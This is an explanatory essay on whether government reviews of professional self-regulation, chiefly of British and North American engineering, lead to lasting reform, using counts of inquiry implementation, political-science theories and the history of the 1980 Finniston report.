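# Whether government reviews of professional self-regulation lead to lasting reform

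## What is professional self-regulation, and when has a reform of it lasted?

Under professional self-regulation, a profession's own bodies set the standards for entry and conduct, and discipline members who break them. Engineers, doctors, lawyers and accountants have all worked under some form of it, and in many countries engineers still do. Governments sometimes commission reviews of these professions, often after a disaster or scandal, and the reviews end in published recommendations. Some reviews changed who controls the profession, but in other cases governments accepted the recommendations and then weakened, delayed or dropped them. Whether such reviews lead to lasting reform now also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments have begun to commission reviews of how to oversee them.

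### What a self-regulating profession does

British professions mostly grew from the bottom up. *Professional (self-)regulation and qualified status in the UK* (Lester, 2025) describes how practitioners usually form an association, decide who may join, and gradually add a code of ethics, training, qualifications and a procedure for expelling members who practise badly. At first the association can only try to persuade employers, clients, insurers and government departments that they are better off dealing with members than with outsiders. Surveyors and some branches of engineering built great authority this way without special legal protection, while other associations stayed small and had little influence on who got work.

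Professions regulate themselves with much the same tools. *Professional Reliance in the Natural Resources Sector* (Casey, 2018) lists them. Casey, a lawyer who knew the field, wrote it to advise the government of British Columbia on how the province's professional bodies govern their members. The profession sets the education and experience that an applicant needs, and in engineering it also accredits the university courses that count. It keeps a register of those who qualify, and most members must renew their registration each year. It publishes a code of ethics and standards of practice. It may require continuing professional development (CPD), meaning training after qualification, and it may audit the work of a sample of members. Discipline usually begins with a complaint. Investigators look into it, and a committee hears the serious cases and can impose the sanctions that the governing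 law or rules allow.

How much that last step hurts depends on what the law attaches to the register. A register alone is a list of people who have met a standard, and nobody has to be on it. If the law protects a title, only registered people may use it, although others may do the work. If the law requires a licence to practise, only registered people may do certain work. Either rule can exist without the other, as Lester's examples of architecture and company audit show. In Britain, only a registered person may use the title "architect", but anyone may design buildings. Anyone may call themselves an auditor, but only a qualified person may audit a company's statutory accounts. An architect who loses registration can therefore carry on working as an "architectural designer", while an auditor who loses the qualification has to stop auditing statutory accounts.

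### Engineers in Britain and in North America

In the United Kingdom, the Engineering Council, a chartered body, keeps a national register of engineers and technicians and licenses 40 professional institutions to assess them. The register held 211,574 people at the end of 2025, according to the Council's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025*. Registration brings a protected title such as Chartered Engineer, but not a licence. Anyone may call themselves an engineer, and in general anyone may practise as one, according to the Council's *Recognition in the UK*. The exceptions are particular kinds of work, most of them dangerous, including gas fitting, aircraft maintenance, the design and inspection of reservoirs and, under an act of 2022, work on higher-risk buildings. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK regulated professions and their regulators* lists every occupation in which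 the law requires a qualification for certain work or for a protected title. It has entries for gas engineers and ships' engineer officers, but none for engineers in general.

In Canada, nobody may practise engineering independently without a licence from one of 12 provincial and territorial regulators. According to Engineers Canada, the national body to which those regulators belong, an unlicensed graduate may do engineering work only if a licensed engineer takes responsibility for it. The title "engineer" is also reserved for licence holders.

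Canadian engineers still regulate themselves, as Ontario shows. Under the Government of Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990), a council governs the profession. Engineers elect 15 to 20 of its members, and the provincial government appoints five to seven more engineers and three to five people from outside the profession, so the elected engineers always outnumber the appointees. The minister may review the council's activities, ask it to do things and give it advice, but the section that lists these powers does not include a power to give it orders. The council's regulations do need the government's approval. This is statutory regulation, meaning regulation by a body that an act of parliament creates and empowers. It is also self-regulation, because most of the people who run the body are engineers elected by other engineers.

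American states also license engineers. According to the New York State Society of Professional Engineers (NYSSPE), Wyoming passed the first such law in 1907, and every state now allows only licensed engineers to sign and seal plans and to offer engineering services to the public. But NSPE, the national society, finds exemptions of varying extent in 53 states and territories. An older source, *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips), counted fourteen states without an "industrial exemption", which typically lets engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence. The counts probably differ because the primer used a narrower definition of exemption. Either way, many American engineers work without a licence, so comparing licensed North America with unlicensed Britain overstates the difference.

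### Charter and statute

Most of the British institutions that qualify engineers hold a Royal Charter. The Crown creates chartered bodies on the advice of the Privy Council, which in practice means government ministers. This does not require an act of parliament or make the bodies answerable to a minister. The Privy Council Office's *Frequently Asked Questions on Royal Charters* describes them as "generally self-regulating". The Privy Council cannot investigate them or require them to change their constitutions. If it tried to force a change by refusing to approve an unrelated amendment, a court could find that it had abused its powers.

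Change therefore has to start inside the body. For example, under the charter of the Engineering Council (2023), an amendment needs three-quarters of the board, then three-quarters of the votes cast by the licensed institutions at a general meeting, and then the Crown's consent. If a reviewer recommends an amendment that those institutions dislike, it still needs their votes to pass.

Parliament can override all this, since an act takes precedence over a charter, but it rarely does. The Privy Council Office knows of no charter revoked since the time of Charles II, and the last court case that sought to forfeit one dates from 1853. The Institute for Government's *Chartered public bodies*, however, gives an example from 2017, when an act revoked the charters of several research councils and merged them into a new agency. The two accounts seem to conflict unless the Office means revocation by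 the Crown or the courts, but they agree that a government facing an unwilling chartered body needs primary legislation. The Institute also observes that charters make less difference for public bodies such as UK Sport, where ministers appoint the chair and control much of the money. Ministers have neither power over a professional institution funded by its members' fees.

Statute also changes the consequences of misusing a professional title. Civil law protects the engineering titles under the Engineering Council's charter, and the Council has to take misuse to court itself. Statute protects titles in the British health professions, and the HCPC, which regulates paramedics, physiotherapists and several other professions, warns that a person who uses a protected title without being on its register may be committing an offence and could be prosecuted.

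### The case for self-regulation and the case against

Defenders of self-regulation argue that judging professional work takes expertise. A patient cannot tell a sound diagnosis from a careless one, and a minister cannot check the calculations for a bridge, but other doctors and engineers can. Lester adds that even where a government has removed practitioners' majority on a regulator's board, the regulator still relies on specialists to interpret the standards, so many such professions arguably still regulate themselves. Defenders also argue that self-regulation saves public money, because members' fees pay for the registrar, the investigators and the hearings. In Ontario the legislature pays only the expenses and remuneration of council members from outside the profession. A state inspectorate of the same reach would need public money and would have to hire its experts from the profession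 anyway.

The usual objection to self-regulation is that members of a profession judge their own colleagues. They share training, employers and friends with the person accused, they have an interest in the profession's good name, and they benefit when entry is hard and competitors are few. Sociologists have long treated the pursuit of exclusive rights over a field of work as one of the purposes of professional organisation, and this aim can conflict with protecting the public. One remedy is to put outsiders on the regulator's council. Another is an oversight regulator, a public body that supervises a profession's regulators, as the Professional Standards Authority does for British health and care regulators and some newer bodies do in Canada.

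Casey's criticism would hold even if every committee were scrupulously fair. He calls himself a strong believer in self-regulation, but he thinks British Columbia asked too much of it when the province cut back direct environmental controls and relied on professionals hired by developers. Discipline committees act only on complaints, audits reach a very small share of members each year and, most importantly, a committee has authority over only one person in each case. He imagines a bad environmental decision caused by a careless professional, a mistake by someone from another profession, poor supervision, vague company policy and unclear legislation. The committee could punish only the carelessness. In a real case, after a complaint about how logging had changed a landscape, the foresters' discipline committee found missing government policies, friction between the government and the employer,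 and confidentiality rules that had hampered the forester. It closed the complaint and had no power over any of those causes. Casey worked from documents and interview summaries and did not speak to the professional bodies himself, so they may have answers he did not hear. The limit on jurisdiction, though, comes from the legislation.

Lester sees no clear evidence that either self-regulation or independent regulation works better, though his paper is a short description of British practice, not a comparison of outcomes. He notes that British governments have traditionally been reluctant to set up a professional regulator unless the public interest was plain and self-regulation was weak, inefficient or failing. Establishing that failure is often the job of a review.

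### What a government review can and cannot do

Reviews go by many names and have different powers. A British public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses to attend and organisations to hand over documents, though it cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Canadian governments can set up commissions of inquiry with similar powers to summon evidence. A committee of experts, or an independent review under one appointed person, normally has no such power and depends on the cooperation of the profession it is examining. Casey, who wrote his report as an adviser to a wider provincial review, could not compel anyone to answer his questions.

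None of these reviews can bind a government to act, even after years of sworn evidence. A minister decides whether to accept a recommendation, parliament decides whether to pass any law needed, and the profession may have to cooperate as well. Casey thought that most of his recommendations needed no new legislation if the professional bodies agreed to carry them out, so those bodies could decide whether to follow much of his advice.

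Some laws give ministers stronger powers. In 2018, British Columbia's act on the health professions allowed an inquiry into a professional body, then directives to that body, and finally the appointment of a public administrator to take over its management. There too, the minister's directive could compel the body to act, but the minister was free to ignore the inquiry's findings.

### Five stages, and a test of ten years

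A review can only recommend, so its success depends on what other people do afterwards. They can stop at several points, and it helps to check each reform at five of them.

1. Government response: the government declares publicly which recommendations it accepts.
2. Enactment: parliament passes the law, ministers make the regulations, or the Crown grants or amends the charter.
3. Entry into force: the new rules take legal effect.
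4. Enforcement: somebody uses the new powers on real people and real cases.
5. Survival: the change is still in force and in use ten years after it took effect.

A reform can take effect years after it is enacted. In 2010 Ontario's legislature amended the definitions in its engineering act. One amendment took effect that October, and the next one in the same schedule took effect in December 2020.

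An invented example shows how a reform can pass the first three stages and fail the fourth. Suppose that a grandstand collapses and an inquiry finds that the surveyors' institute had ignored complaints about the surveyor who approved it. The inquiry recommends an independent tribunal to discipline surveyors. The government accepts within months, parliament passes an act the next year, and a year later the tribunal opens, chaired by a judge. But the institute won an amendment to the bill under which the tribunal hears only cases the institute refers to it, and over the next six years the institute refers none. The government can truthfully report that it carried out the recommendation, although the institute still judges its own members. The amendment is a case of dilution, which means adopting a recommendation in a form that removes the power or independence it was meant to create.

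Something similar has happened to the British press. After the Leveson inquiry into the conduct of newspapers, ministers used a Royal Charter in 2014 to set up the Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a press regulator meets certain criteria. To protect the panel, they required a two-thirds majority in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament for any amendment to its charter. The Institute for Government nonetheless judges the panel largely redundant, because no national newspaper has joined a regulator that the panel recognised. The parallel is loose, since journalism is not a profession with a register and newspapers were free to stay away. But the charter has been in force for more than ten years with little effect on the newspapers that prompted the inquiry.

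A reform counts as lasting if it changes who sets, checks or enforces a profession's standards and is still in force and in use ten years later. Younger reforms that are working count as provisional. A new continuing professional development requirement that the profession writes and polices itself would not qualify, however long it lasted, because the profession would still control its own standards. Nor would a rule that took effect and then lapsed. The rules for teachers in English further education colleges are a partial example. According to Lester, the state made a qualified status compulsory for these teachers through what had been a voluntary association, and this was later partly reversed.

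Ten years is a convention, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer it to eight or fifteen, but a period of about that length is useful. It normally includes at least two British general elections, so a reform has to outlast the ministers who made it and the news coverage that prompted them. It also gives a new regulator time to take cases through investigation, hearing and appeal. The BBC's charter similarly expires and has to be renegotiated every ten years. The ten years start when the law comes into force, since opponents have little reason to attack a law that nobody can yet use.

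The cut-off still gives awkward results for reforms close to it. A regulator that has worked well for nine years does not yet count as a lasting reform, but one that a government abolishes in its eleventh year does. The test also does not measure whether a change did any good. A bad rule can last for decades, and a short-lived one may have prevented harm while it was in force.

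## How often do governments act on reviews, and what is said to explain it?

The closest thing to a success rate for government reviews comes from counts of British public inquiries. Most of these inquiries investigated disasters, crimes and failures in public bodies, and the counts do not list reviews of professions separately. They are still useful, because a minister is as free to act on an inquiry report, adopt only part of it or ignore it as they are with a review of a profession such as engineering.

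### What the British counts measure

The United Kingdom had 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017, and select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who question ministers and publish reports, fully followed up only six of them. The figure comes from *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations*, the Institute for Government's press release for its longer 2017 study. Shepheard, who co-wrote the study, describes the six in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* as the inquiries that received dedicated oversight from a committee.

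The figure measures whether MPs or peers followed up on an inquiry, not what ministers did, so it does not show that nine inquiries in ten failed. Ministers could carry out every recommendation of an inquiry that no committee revisited, or keep ignoring a report after a committee held hearings on it. More importantly, Shepheard points out that the 68 inquiries made over 2,600 recommendations, and that for most of them there is no good account of whether anyone implemented them.

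Health care has something closer to a count of implementation. Lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry, which ministers set up to examine events at the hospital where the nurse Lucy Letby worked, reviewed the recommendations of 29 earlier inquiries. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) reports that public bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400, or a little over a fifth. According to the Solicitors Journal, the lawyers compared the recommendations with comments from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department had an interest in the answer, which would tend to raise the figure. If the lawyers treated recommendations with no surviving paperwork as not adopted, that would lower it.

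It can be just as hard to measure how far a government has acted on a single inquiry. A year after publishing her report on abuse at the Brook House immigration detention centre, the inquiry's chair, Kate Eves, said the government had implemented one of her 33 recommendations. *Public inquiries* (Williams, 2026) reports that the BBC could not be sure whether the government had accepted another 23 and found no information about a further five. With the status of 28 recommendations unclear, the percentage implemented would mean little.

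In a July 2026 paper for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, Warwick law professor Williams concludes that nobody has systematically evaluated what public inquiries achieve. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, came closest in 2018, but it covered only ten inquiries. It found some notable achievements, but also found that no organisation in government or Parliament was responsible for tracking whether departments had carried out recommendations.

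### When does a recommendation count as implemented?

In 1991 Australia's Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody reported on the deaths of Aboriginal people in prisons and police cells. In 2018 the consultants Deloitte Access Economics, under contract to the federal government, reviewed the commission's recommendations and counted most of them as implemented. A group of academics objected that the consultants had relied heavily on what governments reported about themselves, and had given credit for policies and programmes without establishing whether these did what the commission intended.

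Reviewers can report different results for the same recommendation without any of them making an error. For example, a commission might recommend that police check the health of everyone they detain. One reviewer finds the instruction in the police manual and records the recommendation as implemented. Another visits police stations and finds that officers often skip the check. A third looks at deaths in cells and finds no change. In terms of the five stages, the first reviewer stopped at entry into force and the second went on to enforcement. The third asked whether the reform did any good, which is a separate matter.

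Governments' own labels are even less reliable, as the British government showed in its response to a report on public inquiries. In September 2024 a House of Lords committee under Lord Norton published a review of how these inquiries work. Its summary, the UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024), called any failure to implement recommendations, particularly ones a government had accepted, "inexcusable". The committee wanted a new parliamentary body to track recommendations. The following February, the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) marked six of the committee's nine recommendations "ACCEPT".

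In the UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), Lord Norton said that the government had agreed with all six principal recommendations, though he warned about the detail. But those six did not include the tracking body. The government said that this recommendation was for Parliament, which is procedurally correct because ministers do not create select committees. It also said that it could not commit to changing the law at that time.

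The annex to the reply covers recommendations from an earlier Lords committee, which reviewed the same law in 2014. Norton's committee put 25 of them to the government again, plus one in modified form. One would amend the law so that a minister has to announce an inquiry and name its chair separately. Norton's committee pointed out that the government had committed itself to this in 2014. In 2025 the government marked it "UNDER CONSIDERATION" and said that ministers already did it in practice. Another would make ministers explain to Parliament why they had ignored an official body's call for an inquiry. The government marked that one "ACCEPT", but wrote underneath that the matter was for Parliament and promised only guidance and a later update. Anyone compiling statistics from the labels would count it as a success, although ministers have no new duty to explain such decisions.

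Percentages also give every recommendation the same weight. The inquiry into failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust made 290 recommendations, while an inquiry into children's homes in Jersey made eight. A single report with 290 recommendations would account for about a fifth of those in the Thirlwall table. Within one report, one or two recommendations usually matter more than all the others to the question of who controls a profession. A government could agree to revise the leaflets, the training and the forms, refuse to set up an independent regulator, and still claim to have implemented 95% of the list.

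A high count of recommendations acted on does not prove that the inquiry caused the change. Williams notes that Parliament tightened the law on handguns after the Dunblane inquiry, and that new safety rules for offshore platforms followed the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, but he finds it difficult to say whether these laws would have passed anyway. A minister who already has a bill in preparation can present it as a response to the inquiry. Inquiries can also have influence that a count of recommendations would not record. Shepheard credits the report on the death of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager murdered in London, with bringing the idea of institutional racism into public life.

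### Who checks afterwards

Under the Inquiries Act 2005, ministers do not have to respond to an inquiry's recommendations or even acknowledge its findings. By convention, however, the government now publishes a response within about six months, twice as long as the Lords committees asked for, according to *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations* (Ireton, 2025). Ireton, a legal academic at Nottingham Trent University, wrote the briefing for an inquiry into mental health care, to help its recommendations last. An inquiry's legal powers end once its chair tells the minister that the work is complete, so it can do nothing more.

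Some chairs have found ways round this. The Manchester Arena Inquiry picked out recommendations that public bodies could make progress on before it closed, asked for written updates after about three months and witness statements about three months later, and then questioned some witnesses in public. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse told institutions to publish a plan within six months of each recommendation and could compel a statement from any that did not. Sir Brian Langstaff kept the Infected Blood Inquiry open after its final report in May 2024 to monitor the government's response, and did not write his concluding letter to ministers until March 2026. His terms of reference happened to cover how the government responded, which gave him a legal basis for this. The chair of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry declined a request to take evidence on progress, saying the act gave him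 no express power to do so.

These methods depend on the chair being willing to use them and on the inquiry still being open. Parliament outlasts inquiries, and the Commons Health Committee agreed to monitor the Mid Staffordshire recommendations through its regular hearings. But committees have small staffs and changing members, and their remits often do not match an inquiry's subject. Ireton found no announcement of the new committee that the Lords wanted. Williams reports that a Commons committee on public administration is considering whether to take on the role.

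The government has also begun to publish a central record of inquiry recommendations and its responses, as the Grenfell inquiry had asked. In December 2025 McKee and colleagues found that the web page covered only four inquiries. According to Ireton, the record includes only the government's responses, so a recommendation that a professional institution change its own rules would appear without that institution's response. Departments also supply the entries about themselves.

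Ireton calls this kind of reporting "oversight" and distinguishes it from "scrutiny", in which someone independent checks whether the change has happened. The best-known example of scrutiny comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where a royal commission recommended an independent monitor after the 2009 bushfires. The monitor worked with a team of four, inspected sites, raised missed deadlines with named officials and reported to the state parliament every year for four years. Ireton reports that some monitors of this type have achieved 100% implementation of accepted recommendations.

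Ireton's sources for that figure are oral evidence to the Lords committee from Neil Comrie, who was describing his own work as the bushfires monitor, and Alastair Stark, an academic who studies inquiries. The percentage excludes anything the government rejected at the start. A government that agrees to appoint a monitor has probably already decided to act, so it is difficult to tell how much the monitor added.

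An audit office can do a similar job without a new appointment. The inquiry into Northern Ireland's failed subsidy scheme for renewable heating asked the Northern Ireland Audit Office to check progress. Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change*, written from the inquiry's point of view, reports that the auditors used their legal right to enter departments and pressed for evidence beyond officials' own assessments of their work. The Lords committee liked this model for technical questions about public money, but thought auditors would need different expertise for other subjects.

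Where none of these checks exists, bereaved families and survivors often do the checking themselves. INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, wants a permanent National Oversight Mechanism to take over this work for state-related deaths, with a public database and powers to require reports. A backbench bill to create it was still at an early stage in the Commons when Ireton wrote in 2025.

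### Five explanations

The first explanation is that the public loses interest. In a 1972 essay, the American economist Anthony Downs argued that attention to a problem moves through a cycle. Experts know about the problem for years before the public does. An event then alarms people, who expect a quick solution. As they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they lose interest, and another problem replaces it. Downs drew on American examples, chiefly concern about the environment, and did not measure attention systematically.

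If Downs is right that interest fades, recommendations should do worse the longer the gap between the scandal and the law. That gap is long in Britain, where the statutory inquiries that reported in the five years before the UK Government reply had taken nearly five years on average. During the seven years of the Grenfell inquiry, the country had five prime ministers and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state. Comparing fast and slow inquiries would not settle the question, because complicated failures take longer to investigate and are also harder to fix, so slow inquiries could have worse results even if nobody lost interest. Downs also said, however, that the institutions people create while interest is high usually outlive it.

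John Kingdon, a political scientist, put more weight on coincidence. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three separate streams: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections, changes of minister and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when all three meet, usually briefly, and somebody who has been promoting a solution uses the opportunity. Kingdon based this on nearly 250 interviews with people in and around the American federal government who worked on health and transport.

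On Kingdon's account, a review can document a problem and work out a solution, but it cannot create the political conditions for reform. The same report should fare well with a new government looking for a programme and badly with a tired one. A report may also go unused for a decade and then become law after an election or a second scandal, so an early verdict of failure could be wrong. The account is easy to apply with hindsight, since anyone can say after a reform passes that the time was right. To test it, a researcher would have to record the signs beforehand, such as a large majority, a minister who had promised action and a bill ready to introduce. It is also mainly about how issues come up for decision, and explains less about what happens to a law ten years later.

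A third explanation concerns who pays for a reform. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that a reform would cost each of 1,000 practitioners £5,000 a year and save each of 10 million clients £1. The clients would gain £10 million in total and the practitioners would lose £5 million, so the reform would be worth making. But a practitioner would have much more reason to write to an MP than a client, who would save only £1 and would get that saving even if others did all the campaigning.

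Olson's evidence included trade unions, farm organisations and the American Medical Association. Doctors had non-political reasons to join the association, such as its journals and help with malpractice claims, and its lobbying was a by-product. Professions therefore already have offices, staff and subscriptions when a dispute over reform begins. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that such reforms can still pass because a scandal, together with a person able to make use of it, can briefly mobilise the scattered people who would benefit.

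If the two are right, a profession will often accept a popular reform in name and fight over details that few outsiders watch, such as the composition of a board, the wording of a power, the starting date or the budget. Dilution should be most common where only the losers have an association. It should be rarer where an organised group gains from the reform, such as insurers, a rival profession or bereaved families, who have strong reasons to organise even though the wider public does not.

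Most such studies stop when the law passes, but *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows several American reforms after Congress enacted them. In 1986 Congress removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, then put many back over the following years. Its 1978 reform ending federal control of airline fares and routes lasted. Patashnik argues that a reform survives if it breaks up the old arrangements and leads people to invest in the new ones. Congress abolished the board that had controlled the airlines, and the companies rebuilt their networks around competition, so a return to the old system would have hurt many of them. The tax reform left the committees that hand out tax breaks in place, and few voters had any reason to defend a simpler tax code.

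By Patashnik's argument, a reform should last longer if it closes the old disciplinary body and opens a new one with its own staff, income and case law. A new duty for the existing body would be easier to reverse or to let lapse. But a reform may also survive simply because it does so little that nobody bothers to repeal it, so a researcher testing the argument would have to identify people who would lose by the reform's repeal and check that they had defended it.

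The last explanation is how a review is conducted and received in government, which two books consider alongside the politics around it. Stark studied inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain and concluded in *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises* (2018) that they produce more learning than their reputation suggests. *Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change* (2014), edited by Gregory Inwood and Carolyn Johns, collects case studies of Canadian commissions whose effects ranged from major changes in policy to very little.

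Ireton turns this approach into advice, drawing partly on later work by Stark and Sophie Yates. A review should consult widely while designing its recommendations, check that they fit together, and give a small number of named bodies the job of carrying them out. It should make few recommendations and propose a way to check whether they are carried out. If this explanation is right, similar reviews under similar governments should have different results depending on how well their chairs did these things.

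Ireton writes that a smaller number of focused recommendations is more likely to succeed. The evidence for this is mostly the experience of people who have run inquiries, and there are exceptions. Shepheard's best example of follow-up is the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, which made 290 recommendations. The Department of Health published an interim plan within a month and a detailed two-volume plan nine months later, and the Health Committee conducted its own investigation. This follow-up does not prove that the recommendations were implemented well, but the length of the report clearly did not deter the department from responding.

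The five explanations apply to different stages of reform, so several could be true of the same one. Downs and Kingdon are most useful for the period up to enactment, and Olson and Wilson for the bargaining over the details. Design and follow-up matter most when officials have to carry out what ministers have promised, and Patashnik addresses whether the reform lasts.

These explanations conflict on how long a review should take. If attention matters most, a chair should report within months and accept some imperfections. If design matters more, the chair should take the time to test proposals with the people who would have to carry them out. Kingdon would expect the publication date to matter less than whether somebody keeps the proposals ready for the next opportunity.

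### Why the famous cases mislead

Writers on inquiries often cite the same few examples. A 2001 report on children's heart surgery in Bristol proposed changes that might have made the later deaths in Mid Staffordshire less likely. A 2013 inquest into a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, called for changes that might have prevented the Grenfell Tower fire. The inquest into the 2005 London bombings heard that nobody had acted on advice about emergency radios from the inquiry into the 1987 King's Cross fire.

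These are claims about what would have happened, and people tend to state them with more certainty as they repeat them. McKee and colleagues write that the Lords committee "found" that acting on the Bristol report might have avoided the later deaths. The UK Parliament summary of the committee's work says only that the committee "heard" this from its witnesses.

The larger problem, as Shepheard points out, is that people know about these failures only because a later inquiry or inquest uncovered them. There is no such record of recommendations that were ignored without a second disaster following, or of those that a department carried out quietly and well.

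To illustrate the distortion with invented figures, suppose that governments act on 50 of 100 inquiries and ignore the other 50. A similar disaster happens again after five of the inquiries they acted on and ten of those they ignored. The people who investigate these 15 repeats will find that earlier recommendations were ignored in ten cases, and may well report that governments neglect two-thirds of inquiries, when the true share is half. The other 40 ignored inquiries attract no attention, although some may have contained good advice about a danger that has not yet recurred.

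Dunblane and Piper Alpha are well-known successes because visible new rules followed them, so looking only at such cases would make inquiries seem more powerful than they are. The Piper Alpha accident has not been repeated, which is encouraging, but disasters on that scale are rare enough that a long gap between them proves little by itself.

McKee and colleagues describe inquiries as a last resort, which campaigners often obtain only after earlier investigations have failed. Many inquiries therefore deal with subjects on which public bodies have already resisted change for years. Low rates of implementation may partly reflect how difficult those subjects were to reform, and a routine review of a profession, which a minister commissions without any scandal, might not do as badly.

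The same bias can make any of the five explanations seem better supported than it is. Someone who studies only collapsed reforms will nearly always find an organised opponent and a distracted public, because most reforms, including successful ones, have both. A fairer test would start with every review that a government commissioned in some period, including forgotten ones, and track each one from publication.

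## What became of the Finniston report on British engineers?

In January 1980 a committee under Sir Monty Finniston, a metallurgist and former chairman of the British Steel Corporation, recommended that Parliament create an Engineering Authority to register engineers and control the standards of their training. The government praised the report but declined to legislate, and instead set up the Engineering Council under a Royal Charter. The Council still keeps the national register, but the engineering institutions, which Finniston wanted a public body to lead, now hold most of the seats on its board.

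### How the inquiry came about

In the 1970s the engineering institutions decided who counted as a qualified engineer. The Council of Engineering Institutions (CEI), a federation of chartered institutions, awarded the title Chartered Engineer, and its Engineers Registration Board kept a register. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, Lord Gregson told the House of Lords in 1980 that the CEI had begun as a joint council and obtained its own charter in 1965. He thought it was only just beginning to take shape, and others thought the institutions had never given it enough authority to lead them.

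Arthur Palmer, a Labour MP and chartered engineer, did as much as anyone to bring about an inquiry. By his own account in a Commons debate of June 1980 (Hansard, 1980), he sent the prime minister a memorandum in July 1976, and Eric Varley, the industry secretary, took up the idea despite his officials' doubts. Palmer said the prime minister was Harold Wilson, but Wilson had resigned that April. Lord Avebury, who quoted from the memorandum, also dated it to July 1976, so Palmer probably named the wrong prime minister.

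The profession disagreed about whether it needed an inquiry. Palmer's union, the Electrical Power Engineers' Association, supported him, and the Institution of Electrical Engineers campaigned for one. The CEI opposed it. Les Huckfield, who spoke for Labour earlier in the same debate, said that the institutions of mining, production, mechanical and civil engineers did too (Hansard, 1980). Palmer thought this opposition had damaged the CEI, because people later dismissed its criticisms of the report as more obstruction.

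Varley announced the inquiry in July 1977. His terms of reference, in Hansard, asked for a review of four matters "for manufacturing industry":

- industry's need for engineers and the use it made of them
- the institutions' role in educating and qualifying engineers
- the advantages and disadvantages of statutory registration and licensing
- the arrangements in other industrial countries, especially in the European Economic Community

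The restriction to manufacturing gave opponents an argument. John Ward, a Conservative MP and a fellow of the civil and structural engineers' institutions, pointed out that fewer than half of Britain's engineers worked in manufacturing. Civil engineers could reasonably ask why a study of manufacturing should decide how they qualified.

MPs and peers also complained that the report neglected technicians. Varley's terms of reference covered engineers at both "professional and technician level", although Palmer said that nobody had asked the committee to consider technician engineers, the grade below chartered engineers. According to Gregson, the committee did not regard the shortage of technicians as part of its task, so it seems to have read its terms more narrowly than Varley wrote them.

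### What Finniston proposed

The committee started work at the end of 1977 and published its report, *Engineering Our Future*, on 9 January 1980. By then Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives had replaced the Labour government that appointed the committee.

Finniston was mainly concerned with industrial decline. Britain's share of world trade in manufactures had fallen from 15% in 1963 to 9% in 1977, and he blamed this partly on companies, schools and universities that undervalued engineering. He used the term "engineering dimension" for how well manufacturers turn engineering expertise into competitive products. Of his 80 recommendations, 18 were for employers, and many of the others depended on the proposed Authority.

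The Authority Finniston proposed would have 15 to 20 members, with an industrialist as chair. The Secretary of State would choose them, with employers balancing the academic and professional interests. The Authority would report to Parliament, which would fund it, at least at first. It would accredit engineering courses and training, keep the register and encourage the institutions to work together or merge. It would also press companies to make better use of engineers. Finniston wanted to replace the title Chartered Engineer with a new one, Registered Engineer, which would have three grades.

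Finniston did not propose a general licence to practise, so an engineer who stayed off the register could generally have carried on working. Palmer would have considered licences for engineers responsible for nuclear power stations, chemical plants and oil rigs, and some Conservatives wanted to license consultants.

In a Commons debate in early 1981, recorded in Hansard as *Powers to Promote Careers in Industry etc*, the Labour MP Dick Douglas said that Finniston had wanted a body with statutory powers over registration. John MacGregor, a junior industry minister, replied that Finniston had proposed no statutory powers for it. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because an act would have created the Authority and its register without compelling anyone to join. The Authority would therefore have depended on its independence from the institutions, its access to ministers and employers'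 willingness to prefer registered engineers.

### From a statutory Authority to a chartered Council

Ministers reacted warmly at first, saying less than three weeks after publication that they shared the report's broad aims (Hansard, 1980). They then asked more than 350 organisations and individuals for their views on its main recommendations. Over half had replied by 24 March, the junior industry minister Michael Marshall told MPs (Hansard, 1980). He had set a deadline of 1 April but gave some large bodies, including the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), more time to consult their members.

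Marshall summarised the replies in the June debate. Most respondents accepted the diagnosis and supported a new national body, though some were sceptical. Many disliked ministers appointing its members and suggested the Privy Council instead. Palmer called this "a distinction without a difference", since the Lord President of the Council is a member of the government. The CEI wanted three new bodies, one for accreditation and registration, one for professional affairs and one to promote change. Most others preferred a single body.

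William Waldegrave, a Conservative MP who worked part-time for a large engineering company, objected that a government appoints a committee to weigh the evidence from every interest, then goes back to the same interests and weighs their views again. His complaint applies to many reviews. After the Finniston report, the second round gave opponents another chance to win arguments they had lost before the committee, and this time they were negotiating with ministers who could change the outcome.

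Few MPs were paying attention by then. Keith Hampson, a Conservative who supported the Authority, counted ten or twelve members in the chamber and recalled that only three had attended an earlier debate on the report. If public interest fades after a report, as Downs argued, it faded quickly here, although a report on engineering skills never had the emotional force of a disaster inquiry.

The industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, met leaders of the institutions on 2 July. On 7 August, in a written answer to Ward, who was also an elected member of the CEI, he rejected the statutory Authority (Hansard, 1980). He said he would instead ask the Privy Council to recommend a Royal Charter for a new body with similar responsibilities, whose first members the government would nominate for a limited period. Finniston had wanted the Authority to organise its own accreditation visits and assess individual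 applicants, but Joseph expected the new body to set the standards and delegate that work to "nominated institutions".

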